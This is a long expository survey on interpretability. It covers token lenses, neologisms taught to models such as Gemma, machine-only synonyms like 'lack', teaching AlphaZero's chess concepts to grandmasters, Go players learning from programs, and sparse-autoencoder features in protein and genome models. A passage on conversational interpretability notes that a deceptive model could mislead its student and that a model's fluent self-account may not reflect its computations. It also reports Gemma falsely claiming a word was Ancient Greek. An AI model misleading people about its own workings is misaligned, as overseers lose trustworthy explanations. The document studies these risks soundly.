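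Such a token may also be only an approximate name. Qwen might have a feature for a kind of ambiguity that people have never distinguished, and "what does this mean" might be the closest phrase in its vocabulary. A reader couldn't tell this from the list. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues also found positions where they could not interpret the top tokens. These could be noise, concepts that need several tokens, or real content that people fail to recognise. The researchers have not worked out how often each happens, but these positions would be a natural place to look for unfamiliar features.

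Natural language autoencoders are better suited to such features, because a paragraph can describe something that has no name. The rule about A4 in Othello-GPT, for example, takes only a sentence to state. But when ordinary language has no accurate short description, a verbaliser can still score well with a slightly wrong description or a code that readers don't know. The risk of a misleading translation is therefore probably greatest for the features people most need help understanding. Coining a new word for such a feature is another option, but people would still have to learn what it meant.

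Words may be important to the model as well as convenient for the people interpreting it. A language model acts only by producing tokens, so keeping intermediate results in a form close to its vocabulary may be efficient. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues predict that models that can also generate images might develop a visual counterpart to this form. Finding one would support the efficiency explanation, but researchers would need a method that could return something other than words.

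The swaps are good evidence that Sonnet uses some familiar concepts as steps in its reasoning, which is a stronger claim than that people can read some of its states. They also let people predict new answers without running the network, though not always correctly. For example, someone who knows that "spider" is in the lens and that ants have six legs can predict the result of swapping in "ant". This supports the familiarity view for this kind of reasoning, but the swaps do not show that the model reasons only in familiar concepts.

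Even a correct translation may leave out what people need to predict other behaviour. When Sonnet silently counted the characters in a 40-character line, the lens showed "forty" and nearby numbers such as 39 and 41. This output identifies the count but does not show how the model computes or uses it. Haiku's line-breaking heads would be a good test for a natural language autoencoder, because researchers already know how those heads work. A description such as "near the end of the line" would be true, but nobody could use it to predict that a single head confuses 5 remaining characters with 17.

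## New words for concepts a model uses

When no existing word fits a feature well, researchers can coin one. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people will have to do this to understand AI, and they describe a way to teach a language model a new word. The method works well for controlling what a model writes, but it is less clear that people who use such a word learn the concept behind it.

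### The argument for new words

Hewitt and colleagues start from the premise that humans and machines divide the world into concepts differently. One of their examples is a move that surprised experts when the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. They suggest that AlphaGo had recognised a general pattern that players had no concept for. This is possible, but nobody has identified such a pattern, and the program may instead have calculated further ahead.

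If machines do have such concepts, people need words for them at a useful level of detail. A word for the exact placement of the chairs around one table would rarely be useful, while "thing" applies to so much that it conveys very little. Hewitt and colleagues compare a full account of a network's computations to the word that is too specific, and a description of only its inputs and outputs to the word that is too general. Successful new words, such as "doomscroll", are somewhere in between.

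They also argue that existing words encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to find what one expects. In 2017, OpenAI described a "sentiment neuron", a single unit whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative. The name encourages people to assume that the unit matches the human idea of sentiment, while a new word would remind them to look for differences. The worry is realistic, since the dictionary entry labelled "coffee" also responded to "coffin". But an arbitrary new word gives people nothing to test, whereas the label "coffee" at least implies that "espresso" should activate the entry.

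Hewitt and colleagues argue for coining new words even though existing language may be able to describe any concept at sufficient length, because long descriptions are impractical. People who had to describe a house every time they mentioned one would find it hard to talk about houses, and could not form words like "houseboat". This is a good reason to coin words, but it doesn't refute the familiarity view, because a new word could abbreviate a description in familiar terms, as "high-low frequency detector" does. On the fluency view, the abbreviation matters more, because people can reason with a short term in ways they can't with a paragraph.

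### Teaching a word to a model

A language model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary. To teach it a new word, Hewitt and colleagues add a token whose embedding starts as a copy of an ordinary word's, such as that of "ensure". They write prompts that contain the new token, and pair each prompt with one response that shows the intended concept and another that does not. They then adjust only the new embedding to make the first response more likely relative to the second, so the model behaves exactly as before whenever the new word is absent.

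They tried this on Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google. In one experiment, they replaced "ensure" with a new word in requests for responses of 400 to 600 words or 600 to 1,000 words. On instructions not used in training, the model never met either length requirement when the request used "ensure", but often did when it used the new word.

Another word was meant to make answers more varied. When the researchers asked Gemma to guess a number from 1 to 9, it nearly always chose 5 or 7. After 100 guesses, it had found a randomly chosen number only about 20% of the time. Ten random guesses would find it 69% of the time (1 − (8/9)¹⁰ ≈ 0.69). With the new word, Gemma's guesses varied much more and its chance of success rose sharply.

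In both experiments, people already had the concept and taught it to the model. Hewitt and colleagues also trained a word for a concept that came from the model, namely what Gemma itself rates as a good answer. Gemma wrote seven answers to each of 50 instructions and scored them from 1 to 5, and the researchers trained the word on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. They then used the word to ask for new answers. Gemma gave an average score of 3.8 to answers that were meant to be "extremely" good in this sense and 3.2 to those meant to be "extremely not" good. In one of the "extremely not" good answers, Gemma refused to provide a tiramisu recipe because it might be unsafe. This made sense to the researchers because they had read the earlier answers and scores and noticed that refusals were often among the lowest-scoring. They could have used the word without knowing this.

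### Asking the model what a word means

In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can explain new words it has been taught. They taught Gemma-3-4B-IT seven words, one at a time, for properties of answers such as being short or flattering the user. The training included no descriptions of the words. They then asked the model for synonyms of each word and asked it 12 questions about the kind of answer the word referred to. Gemini-2.5-Flash summarised the replies to these questions as a single instruction.

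These descriptions could easily have been invented, so the researchers tested them by "plug-in evaluation". They replaced the new word in a prompt with a synonym or the longer description, and measured whether the model's answers changed in the same way. In the results below, 0% means no change from Gemma's ordinary answers and 100% means that the property was as strong as in the training examples:

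| Property of the answers | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusing to answer | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The long descriptions did nearly as well as the words, even though the model that wrote them had seen only examples. But a high score does not mean that a description is accurate. The description for wrong answers was an instruction to produce random characters, misspellings and random single words. Such answers would be wrong, and the description scored 127%, but the training examples came from a model that had been asked for factually wrong or otherwise flawed answers, not for gibberish. Gemini may also have derived some descriptions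 from how Gemma wrote. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this for the word that produced frequent uses of "like", because Gemma's replies to the questions were full of "like".

*Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (Park, Ramamurthi and Terry, 2025) independently tested new words on another model, Mistral 7B, and found that they can control answers but have little advantage over ordinary instructions. A word for short answers scored 95.5%, compared with 94.8% for plain English instructions. For answers suited to children, the word scored 69.2% and the instructions 85.7%. Using both words together weakened both effects, and the score for child-friendliness fell to 23.4%. Mistral gave sensible synonyms, including "brief" for the first word and "childlike" for the second, but it sometimes described the second with invented words such as "Poornessily".

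New words should be more useful for concepts that are hard to put into instructions. Hewitt and colleagues taught a model a word for answers that a stronger Gemini model would rate as more probable than a reference answer. With the word in the prompt, 67% of answers met this standard, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead. People can define this concept, but most probably could not tell to which of two answers Gemini would assign the higher probability, and being able to use the word would not help them.

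### Synonyms that only work on machines

*Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a summary of this research, describes an early experiment in which the researchers trained a new word to make Gemma give single-sentence answers. When they asked Gemma for synonyms, one of its suggestions was "lack", which they first took for a negative result. Then they tried asking Gemma to "Give me a lack answer", and the average length of its answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Its tiramisu recipe became "Okay. Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The same request reduced the median length of answers from Gemini-2.5-Flash, which had never seen the new word, from 37 sentences to 4.

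Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, meaning a word that people would consider unrelated to another word but that has a similar effect on a model. Asking for a "record" answer left the average at 42.8 sentences, so the effect is not just a response to any odd request. Gemma explained "lack" by saying, falsely, that the new word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without".

Some other strange synonyms may describe what remained of the existing word that the new word was copied from. Gemma's synonyms for the word that produced short answers included "exact", "precise" and "accurate", and the researchers had started that word as a copy of "accurate". The word for frequent use of "like" started as a copy of "single", and its synonyms included "solitary" and "lone". Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, report a clear case of this. They started a word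 as a copy of "thing" and trained it on reckless advice about extreme sports. When they asked the model OLMo what the word meant, its most common answers were "entity" and "object", much as they were for an untrained copy. Qwen's answers included "risky" and "careless", though "imbalance" was far more common, and Gemma's had nothing to do with danger.

Machine-only synonyms show that plug-in evaluation cannot test whether people understand a description. The word "lack" passes this evaluation and also works on a second model, but it would mislead most readers. Natural language autoencoders carry a similar risk. Researchers could run a fairer test by giving people the description and asking them to sort new answers by whether each has the property.

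### From using a word to having a concept

A word that controls a model lets people produce a concept's effects on demand. In their first paper, Hewitt and colleagues point out that being able to refer to a concept is not the same as understanding it. They count a new word as successful if it lets people communicate something useful, and add that the concept should be just beyond what people already understand, so that they can learn it with help. This is a reasonable standard for a tool, but someone could meet it by typing the word and accepting whatever the model returned.

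Control and recognition can come apart in models too. In a pilot study on two small Qwen models, Africa and Holmes trained words for two concepts using only requests of the form "Give me a … answer", as in the earlier work. In 11 of 12 tests, the model then failed to recognise new examples of the concept or to compare them consistently. Words nearly always passed when the training instead asked the model to:

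- name the behaviour in an example
- decide whether an example showed it
- choose which of two examples showed more of it
- pick the change that would make it disappear

People don't learn as language models do, but these exercises would be a sensible start for them too. The last one is especially useful because it requires people to separate the concept from things that tend to accompany it. For instance, someone who thought Gemma's concept of a good answer was based on length would choose the wrong change if it was actually based on rich language.

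A word may also help a model only as far as the model has experience with the concept. In *Skill Neologisms*, Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar (2026) asked several models to combine pairs of binary digits, giving them three examples each time. For the operation XOR, which outputs 1 when the two digits differ, adding the name to the examples helped more than adding a written description. For XNOR, which outputs 1 when the digits are the same, neither helped. The operations are equally simple, but "XOR" appears about 15 times as often in recent text, so the models had probably practiced it far more. *Concept Tokens* (2026) reports that a learned word could pick out the Eiffel Tower, which the model already knew about, but that a word for an invented tower in Montevideo conveyed only the general idea, and the model made up many of the details.

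### Learning from the model in conversation

Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose that a model should teach people its concepts over a long conversation. The model would track what the learner knows and finds confusing, and adapt its explanations to that. In their imagined example, a chess tutor introduces an unfamiliar idea as "super_chess_37", sets puzzles that are slightly too hard for the player to solve alone, and answers questions. The name lets them discuss the idea before the player fully understands it.

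One proposed way to measure what people have learned about a concept is to ask them to predict whether it applies to new examples. Someone learning which answers a model judges to be good, for instance, would read a new question and answer, predict the model's judgment, and then compare the prediction with the actual judgment. If researchers can't obtain the model's judgment directly, they could instead measure whether the learner gets better at a task that uses the concept, such as winning chess games.

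The prediction test is close to what de Regt's criterion requires, because the learner has to apply the concept without running the model. But Gemma usually gives its own answers a score of 4, so a learner could do well by always predicting 4. Asking which of two answers with different scores was rated higher would avoid this, since guessing would be right only half the time. The pairs should also cover new topics and include long but low-scoring answers, to identify people who have learned only that Gemma tends to score longer answers higher. To test whether the new word itself helps, researchers would need to compare a group that learns with the word to one that sees the same examples without it.

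Conversation is also a difficult method to study. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) objects that the explanation depends on the path each conversation takes, which makes results hard to reproduce or compare, and that a model's fluent account of itself may not reflect its computations. Kim and colleagues recognise both problems. They note that models often don't know why they behave as they do, and that a deceptive model could mislead its student, so they recommend other methods when safety is at stake. They propose ending each conversation with a written summary that other people could check, and using language models in place of students during development. Replacing students with models would make experiments cheaper, but the "lack" example is a reason not to rely on it, because a second model may understand an explanation that means nothing to people.

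Kim and colleagues offer only hypothetical examples and report no experiment with human learners. Hewitt and colleagues evaluated their new words by counting words and sentences in a model's answers and by having other models score the answers. The later studies of new words also measured models' behaviour. None of this work shows that a person who can use a new word can then recognise its concept in new cases. The closest evidence comes from chess, where four grandmasters tried to learn ideas from the program AlphaZero by studying positions.

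## Teaching AlphaZero's chess concepts to grandmasters

AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, and became stronger than any person. If it uses chess ideas that people lack, the world's best players should have the best chance of learning them. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) extracted candidate ideas from AlphaZero's activations and tried to teach them to four grandmasters. The players found AlphaZero's moves more often afterwards, but it is uncertain whether they learned particular concepts.

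### Human ideas in a self-taught program

AlphaZero consists of a neural network and a search procedure. The network takes a position and outputs a probability for each legal move and an estimate of the game's result. The search procedure uses the network to explore sequences of moves and replies, then chooses a move.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, used linear probes to look for familiar concepts in AlphaZero's network. Many of these concepts, such as king safety and piece mobility, already had precise definitions in the code of Stockfish, a conventional chess program. The probes recovered many of them from the trained network, but did much worse on a network with random weights. The relative piece values in AlphaZero's network also came to roughly match those taught to beginners.

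Even some of the probes' mistakes made sense. One probe estimated Stockfish's overall score for a position. In all 12 extreme cases where its estimate was too favourable to White, Black's queen was about to be captured in an exchange. AlphaZero's network had probably already accounted for the capture, whereas Stockfish accounts for captures like this through search.

For most concepts, the probes stopped improving about halfway through the network. McGrath and colleagues split the later layers' activations into recurring patterns, most of which they could not explain. The later layers were therefore a natural place to look for unfamiliar features.

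Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found a similar pattern in a transformer that plays at grandmaster level without search. Probes for six human concepts, such as control of the centre, were up to about 85% accurate in early layers but only 50 to 65% by layer 15 of 18. The probes also did worse on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting positions. Accuracy for knights on strong outposts, for example, fell from 84% to 72%.

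Lomasov and colleagues call the deeper representations "alien", but their results don't show that people can't understand them. Linear probes on Othello-GPT also failed when the discs were labeled "black" and "white", but worked with the labels "mine" and "theirs". Lomasov and colleagues also cite evidence that chess networks learn to look ahead, so the later layers might represent future moves more than the current position.

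### Chosen lines and rejected lines

Schut and colleagues used AlphaZero's own move choices because they could not use ordinary probes, which need labelled examples. From 1,308 self-play games, they took 3,974 positions in which the final version and a slightly weaker version from earlier in training chose different moves. AlphaZero must have learned whatever explained the difference late in training, when it was already very strong.

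In each position, the search supplies the line AlphaZero chose and others that it rejected as clearly worse. The researchers assumed that some concept explains the choice, and that a single direction in the activations carries it. Let *z*ₜ⁺ be the activation after *t* moves of the chosen line, and *z*ₜ⁻ the activation after *t* moves of a rejected one. The concept vector *v* has to satisfy

*v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻

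at every step. If AlphaZero chose the line because it gives the pieces more freedom, for instance, *v* should score positions higher when the pieces are freer. For a concept that AlphaZero is trying to avoid, the inequality is reversed. Many vectors could meet these conditions, so the method picks the one whose entries have the smallest total size, which tends to leave most entries at zero. (A vector containing only zeros would satisfy the conditions as printed, so in practice the two sides presumably have to differ by some margin.) The researchers added rejected lines that branch off later in the sequence, to make it less likely that *v* would fit one comparison by accident.

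They first tried the method on known concepts. Their longer preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), reports that vectors for standard strategic themes satisfied about 92% of the conditions on new positions. When the researchers pushed the network's activations towards such a vector, the network solved more puzzles on that theme. This is good evidence that the method can find directions the network uses, but they reported this test only for themes people already knew. They checked the new concepts mainly with two filters.

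### Teachable and new

The first filter tests whether another network can learn the concept. For each vector, the researchers collected prototypes, which are positions where AlphaZero's chosen line again scores higher on the vector than a rejected line. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version's preferred move on fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained it to imitate the final version on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained another copy of the student on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

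This stage removed 97.6% of the vectors. In Schut and colleagues' examples, students learned a concept faster from its prototypes than from random positions. They also improved more on random positions, so they must have learned some general chess skill from the prototypes as well.

The second filter tests whether the concept is new to people. The researchers ran the network on 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmasters' games, then derived a set of basic directions from each group of activations. They tried to rebuild each concept vector from *k* directions of one kind and then from *k* of the other. The novelty score is

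(error using human games) − (error using AlphaZero's games).

A vector passed only if this was positive for every *k* they tried. The filter removed 27.1% of the vectors that passed the first, so about 17 in every 1,000 passed both.

The novelty filter compares how AlphaZero's network represents positions from two sets of games, so a concept can pass even if grandmasters already know it. They may know an idea well but rarely reach positions that call for it. The teachability filter keeps only concepts that a network very like AlphaZero can learn from examples. People might fail to learn some of these concepts, and might be able to learn some that the filter discarded.

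### Four players and 103 answers

The preprint thanks the four participants by name: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. The results are anonymous. Each player studied three or four concepts, with different concepts for different players, and worked at home in three phases:

1. They spent two hours on four puzzles per concept, choosing a move in each and writing down their thoughts.
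2. They spent one hour studying the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred line and a few alternatives.
3. They spent two hours on new puzzles for the same concepts, again about four for each.

The researchers randomly divided the puzzles between the first and third phases. They never told the players which concept a puzzle belonged to, and they gave no names or descriptions for the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, unless the player's notes gave the wrong reason for it.

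| Grandmaster | Before | After | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

(The published table gives the fourth player's change as 6 points, which would fit a score of 7 out of 16.)

All four grandmasters improved. If each player had been equally likely to do better or worse the second time, the chance of all four improving would have been 1 in 16. Nearly half of the 11 extra correct answers came from the player who had gotten none right the first time.

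Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because whole-puzzle changes that match these counts and this average give a standard error of at least 0.3. The average gain would still be more than two and a half standard errors above zero, but that calculation treats the 13 results as independent, although they came from only four people. The researchers call the study a proof of concept.

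### A bishop that goes the long way round

One puzzle from the first phase shows what the players had to learn. White has a bishop to bring into play, and the grandmaster put it on its natural square, e3, near the centre. AlphaZero first moves it to g5, where Black can drive it away by advancing a pawn from h7 to h6. If Black does so, the bishop retreats to e3. Each side has then spent an extra move, and the only lasting difference is that Black's pawn is on h6 instead of h7.

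That difference matters in one of the lines that can follow. White gives up the queen, which players usually value at nine points, for a knight and a bishop worth about six together. White has no immediate checkmate and goes on developing the other pieces. If the pawn is on h6, Black's king is exposed and White stands better, but if it is still on h7, White is losing.

After studying AlphaZero's analysis, the player wrote that the move "is clever as it provokes h6". The player added that Black's usual plan of advancing another pawn to f5 would now be less effective, and that White's pawns could target the pawn on h6. Someone who had only memorised the move could not have given these reasons, but they consist entirely of familiar chess ideas. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that strong players have long provoked pawn moves in this way. They think the combination with a slow, strategic queen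 sacrifice may be new.

Another puzzle for the same concept looks quite different. AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move and later advances one of the pawns in front of its own king, which players normally avoid. The grandmaster, who had proposed an attack on the other side of the board, called the pawn advance "not natural". In the third phase, the same player solved two of the four new puzzles for this concept, after solving none of the first four. One answer was a bishop move that forces a black rook into passive defence before White starts play elsewhere.

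Schut and colleagues admit that it is not immediately clear exactly what these positions have in common. They describe the concept as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to achieve strategic and preventive aims, which would fit a great deal of good chess. They also found statistical links between this concept and the known concepts of gaining space and recapturing pieces. But their map of such links contains 29% of all possible ones, so a few links don't identify a concept very well.

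One player failed to learn another concept, which involved giving up material for space. The player found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle of this kind in the first phase, but rejected it in a similar puzzle in the third because the opponent could stay a pawn ahead. AlphaZero lets the opponent have the material and keeps pushing its own pawn up the side of the board.

### A concept or better guesses

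*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess, questions whether the players lacked any concepts. Grandmasters often notice the right idea and reject it because they overlook a move several steps later, so they may have missed AlphaZero's moves simply because they calculate less well. The bishop puzzle fits this explanation, since players have to calculate to see that the pawn on h6 makes the queen sacrifice work. Schut and colleagues also noticed that players in the third phase often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose another, which fits too. The objection explains the players' improvement less well, because nobody's calculation gets much better in an hour.

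The players may instead have learned what kind of answer to expect. After an hour with AlphaZero's solutions, a grandmaster could reasonably conclude that the right move would often be quiet and ignore material, and might involve the far side of the board. That expectation would raise their scores on puzzles for any of the concepts. Schut and colleagues reply that top players routinely search for unobvious moves anyway. That is true, but these players had just studied 12 or 16 examples of the kind that would count as correct. At least one of them, Kramnik, already knew AlphaZero's play well because he had analysed its games as a co-author of McGrath and colleagues' paper.

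The scoring makes this harder to rule out, because it rewards agreement with AlphaZero even where other moves are just as good. A player could score higher by learning to predict which of these moves AlphaZero picks, without getting better at chess. In one drawn position, AlphaZero made a move that simplified the game and settled the draw. A grandmaster objected that the move gave a human opponent no chance to go wrong, and called it "practically definitely a wrong move". AlphaZero's play assumes an equally strong opponent, so it doesn't favor a difficult draw over an easy one.

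Predicting AlphaZero's moves in new positions is still worth something, since it nearly meets de Regt's test of intelligibility if the prediction comes from grasping the concept. The study lacks a comparison that would show whether it does. The researchers trained some student networks on random positions to separate the effect of a concept from general improvement, but no grandmaster studied random positions from AlphaZero's games. They could also have tested each player on concepts that only the other players had studied. Equal improvement on those would suggest that the players had picked up AlphaZero's general style.

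A more direct test would be to mix puzzles from several concepts and ask the players to sort them by concept. Researchers could also weaken one concept vector inside the network and ask the players to predict in which positions AlphaZero would choose a different move. A player who could predict this would understand something about the network as well as about chess.

The short study time probably hurt the players' results. They had an hour for 12 puzzles, or five minutes each, and only four examples of a concept that the researchers could barely describe. Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try their own moves and see AlphaZero's replies, which would be a step towards the conversational teaching that Kim, Hewitt and colleagues propose. With more time and such feedback, the players might have improved more or been able to say what they had learned.

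### What Go players learned

Professional Go players have had years to learn from superhuman programs, and far more data exist on the results. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined the first 60 moves of professional games played between 1950 and 2021, more than 5.8 million moves in all. They scored each move with KataGo, a superhuman Go program. If KataGo's preferred move would win 60% of the time and the player's move 57%, the player's move scored 97 out of 100.

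The quality of Go play changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of other strong programs in 2017. Players also began to depart from all previously recorded games after fewer moves. Before these programs, the new moves scored on average 0.61 points lower than other moves, adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, the gap was about 0.09 points.

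*Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* raises the possibility that players simply copied the programs, noting that human moves have matched a program's choices much more often since 2017. Copying probably explains some of the improvement, but Shin and colleagues found several signs that it does not explain all of it. Moves that differed from KataGo's choice, about 60% of them, also improved, as did moves made just after the opponent had left the program's preferred sequence. Moves 21 to 50 improved too, and by that stage nearly every game is in a position that nobody has seen before.

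Players may learn more from a program when they can see its analysis as well as its moves. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020) examines 1.3 million moves by Korean professional Go players. The players did not improve meaningfully after AlphaGo's victory in March 2016, when they could see only its moves. They improved after October 2017, when free programs such as Leela Zero let them see planned replies and estimated chances of winning for any position. Shin, Kim and Kim conclude that people learn more from a program's reasoning than from its actions. This is plausible, but the free programs also gave players unlimited practice, and the comparison can't separate the two effects.

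Access to the new Go programs does seem to have been important. *Computers and chess masters*, a review of research on elite players, describes a natural experiment in which Go players who could use the programs improved significantly, while those serving in the Korean army, who had no access, did not. The grandmaster study had no comparison group of this kind.

Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured how much the outcome in one area of the board depends on what happens in others. They added stones at random to a position and recorded which areas changed owner together in KataGo's predictions. In professional games, this interdependence was higher after 2016 than before, and closer to the level in games between strong programs. But it began to rise around 2008, when Go programs were improving but still much weaker than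 professionals, so AlphaGo cannot have started the trend. Players also still make errors more often as unsettled fights accumulate, while the programs' error rates seem to stay low. Professionals have apparently learned to enter complicated positions, but not to handle them as well as programs do.

The Go evidence supports the fluency view more strongly than the grandmaster study does, because many players improved over several years in positions they could not have memorised. They learned by practising with a program's moves and predictions, without anyone extracting concepts from its activations or naming them. They came to understand Go better, but none of these studies tested whether the players could say what a program's network represents, or predict how its play would change if someone altered an activation.

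## Unnamed features in models of proteins, genomes and disease

A chess program's concepts are only about chess, but a model trained on proteins or DNA learns from the products of evolution, so one of its unnamed features might reflect an undiscovered biological fact. If biologists can work out what the feature responds to, they can check it against living things as well as against the model.

### Filling in missing amino acids

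A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. The order of the amino acids largely determines how the chain folds and what the protein does. To train a protein language model, developers hide some letters in natural proteins and adjust the model until it can predict them from the rest. *Trainable subnetworks reveal insights into structure knowledge organization in protein language models* notes that these models also encode information about folded shapes, although their training data contain only sequences. One reason is that some pairs of amino acids tend to change together during evolution, often because they touch in the folded protein, so each helps predict the other.

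Genome models do something similar with the four letters of DNA. Evo 2, described in *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026), learned to predict the next letter in a DNA sequence by training on 9 trillion letters.

Few people can see what a list of protein sequences has in common, so researchers compare features with databases instead. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on a small version of the protein model ESM-2, with 10,240 features for each of its six layers. They compared these features with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database that records, for example, which amino acids in a protein bind to a metal.

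A comparison of this kind combines two numbers. Precision is the share of the amino acids activating a feature that belong to the concept. Recall is the share of the concept that the feature finds. The combined score is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

One feature responded to two amino acids in each tyrosine recombinase domain, a section of protein hundreds of amino acids long. Its precision was perfect, but its recall was 0.011, which gives an F1 of about 0.02. Simon and Zou therefore counted a domain as found if the feature responded anywhere in it, which raised its F1 to 1. They considered a feature matched to a concept if its F1 for that concept was above 0.5 in two separate sets of proteins.

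This rule works for narrow features but accepts labels for broad ones too easily. Three features matched the beta barrel, a barrel-shaped section, of one family of bacterial proteins. One responded almost only to that family's barrel, while the other two responded to beta barrels in general. The lowest of the three scores was 0.611. If recall were perfect, that score would mean a precision of 0.44, so the label would be wrong for more than half of the amino acids that activate the feature.

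### The features that match nothing

In the best layer, 2,548 features matched a concept, about a quarter of that layer's features. Across all layers, the share was under 20%. At most 46 individual neurons in any layer matched a concept. When Simon and Zou shuffled the model's weights, no features matched the biological concepts, although hundreds still responded to particular amino acids. Their test therefore distinguishes trained from random networks, which automatic labels for language-model features often fail to do.

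More than four-fifths of the features had no match, but many of these may represent things biologists already know. Simon and Zou asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to describe 1,200 randomly chosen features, and it identified one as responding to a type of helix that has a name but no Swiss-Prot label. Claude could use the descriptions to predict fairly well how strongly new proteins would activate each feature (median correlation 0.72). But it also had the database's notes on each protein, so it was likely to describe features in terms of existing knowledge. Databases also cover some areas sparsely. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* reports that by 2025 a leading collection of short protein patterns had only about 350 entries.

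The share of features with labels also depends heavily on the method. *RumiFold* (2026) matched 13.7% of one protein model's features to a much larger set of database concepts, compared with 1.1% for an untrained dictionary. In *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026), GPT-5 wrote a description for each of another model's 16,384 features. Neither figure measures how many features reflect something unknown to biologists.

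### When the database is wrong

Simon and Zou found cases where a feature seemed to activate on the wrong protein because the database was incomplete. One feature activates on a single amino acid in the Nudix box, a short pattern found in certain enzymes. All but one of the proteins that strongly activated it had the Nudix label in Swiss-Prot. A second database, InterPro, confirmed that the remaining protein also contains a Nudix pattern. They used another feature to find a missing label for a section found in some protein-cutting enzymes.

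Both of those features matched a familiar concept, and only the proteins lacked labels. A group of features with no Swiss-Prot match is closer to a discovery. These features respond to glycosyltransferases, enzymes that attach sugars to other molecules. In one of these enzymes, the amino acids that activated a feature were right next to the labelled binding sites for a sugar compound and magnesium. Simon and Zou suggested that the feature marks the same binding sites in related proteins where nobody has labelled them. They say this needs further validation, for example by changing those amino acids in the laboratory and measuring whether the enzyme still binds the sugar.

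*Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* offers similar candidates. Features linked to heat resistance in nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, responded to known causes, such as chemical bonds that hold the chain together, and to amino acids that nobody had previously identified as stabilising. Biologists could replace these amino acids and measure whether the nanobody unfolds at a lower temperature.

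### A virus feature in Evo 2

The Arc Institute, which led the work on Evo 2, trained a sparse autoencoder on the model with the interpretability company Goodfire. Some of its features respond to exons, the parts of a gene that remain after cells cut out the introns between them. The researchers used these features to mark exons and introns in part of the woolly mammoth's genome, which was not in the training data.

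Another feature responds to prophages, viruses whose DNA has become part of a bacterium's genome. In *LAMBDA*, Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues (2026) tested it on 80 bacterial genomes containing 386 verified prophages. In some genomes it responded cleanly to the prophages, but in others it was noisy or responded mostly elsewhere. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.636 after they smoothed its output. A classifier trained on Evo 2's activations scored 0.680, and the best conventional tool scored about 0.79. "Prophage" is therefore a reasonable summary of the feature, but someone who relied on that label in a little-studied bacterium could easily be misled.

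Lindsey and colleagues also examined 305 regions that classifiers built on Evo 2 and other genome models had flagged but that did not overlap any known prophage. They judged 22 to be likely viruses and 92 to be possible ones. The other 191 had only weak signs of a virus, were other kinds of mobile DNA, or were unlikely to be viruses. These detections came from classifiers, not from the prophage feature, but the results are a reason not to generalise from a few successes like the Nudix box to unexpected detections as a whole.

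### Antibody features that predict but do not steer

A feature can be a good indicator of a property without helping to produce it. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs* (Haque, Turnbull and colleagues, 2025) examined p-IgGen, a small model that generates antibody sequences one amino acid at a time. Human cells build part of each antibody from one of several J gene segments, most often one called IGHJ4. The researchers found a feature that identified IGHJ4 antibodies with an F1 of 0.75, compared with 0.51 for always guessing IGHJ4. But strengthening that feature, or either of the next two best candidates, did not reliably make the model generate more IGHJ4 antibodies.

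The positions of these features suggest why. Two of the three respond to amino acids that all human J segments share, but only after a sequence typical of IGHJ4. By then, the model has already generated much of what distinguishes the segment, so the features may reflect what other parts of the model determined earlier. Haque and colleagues suggest that the dictionary may also have split the gene's identity among several features, in which case strengthening just one would not be enough.

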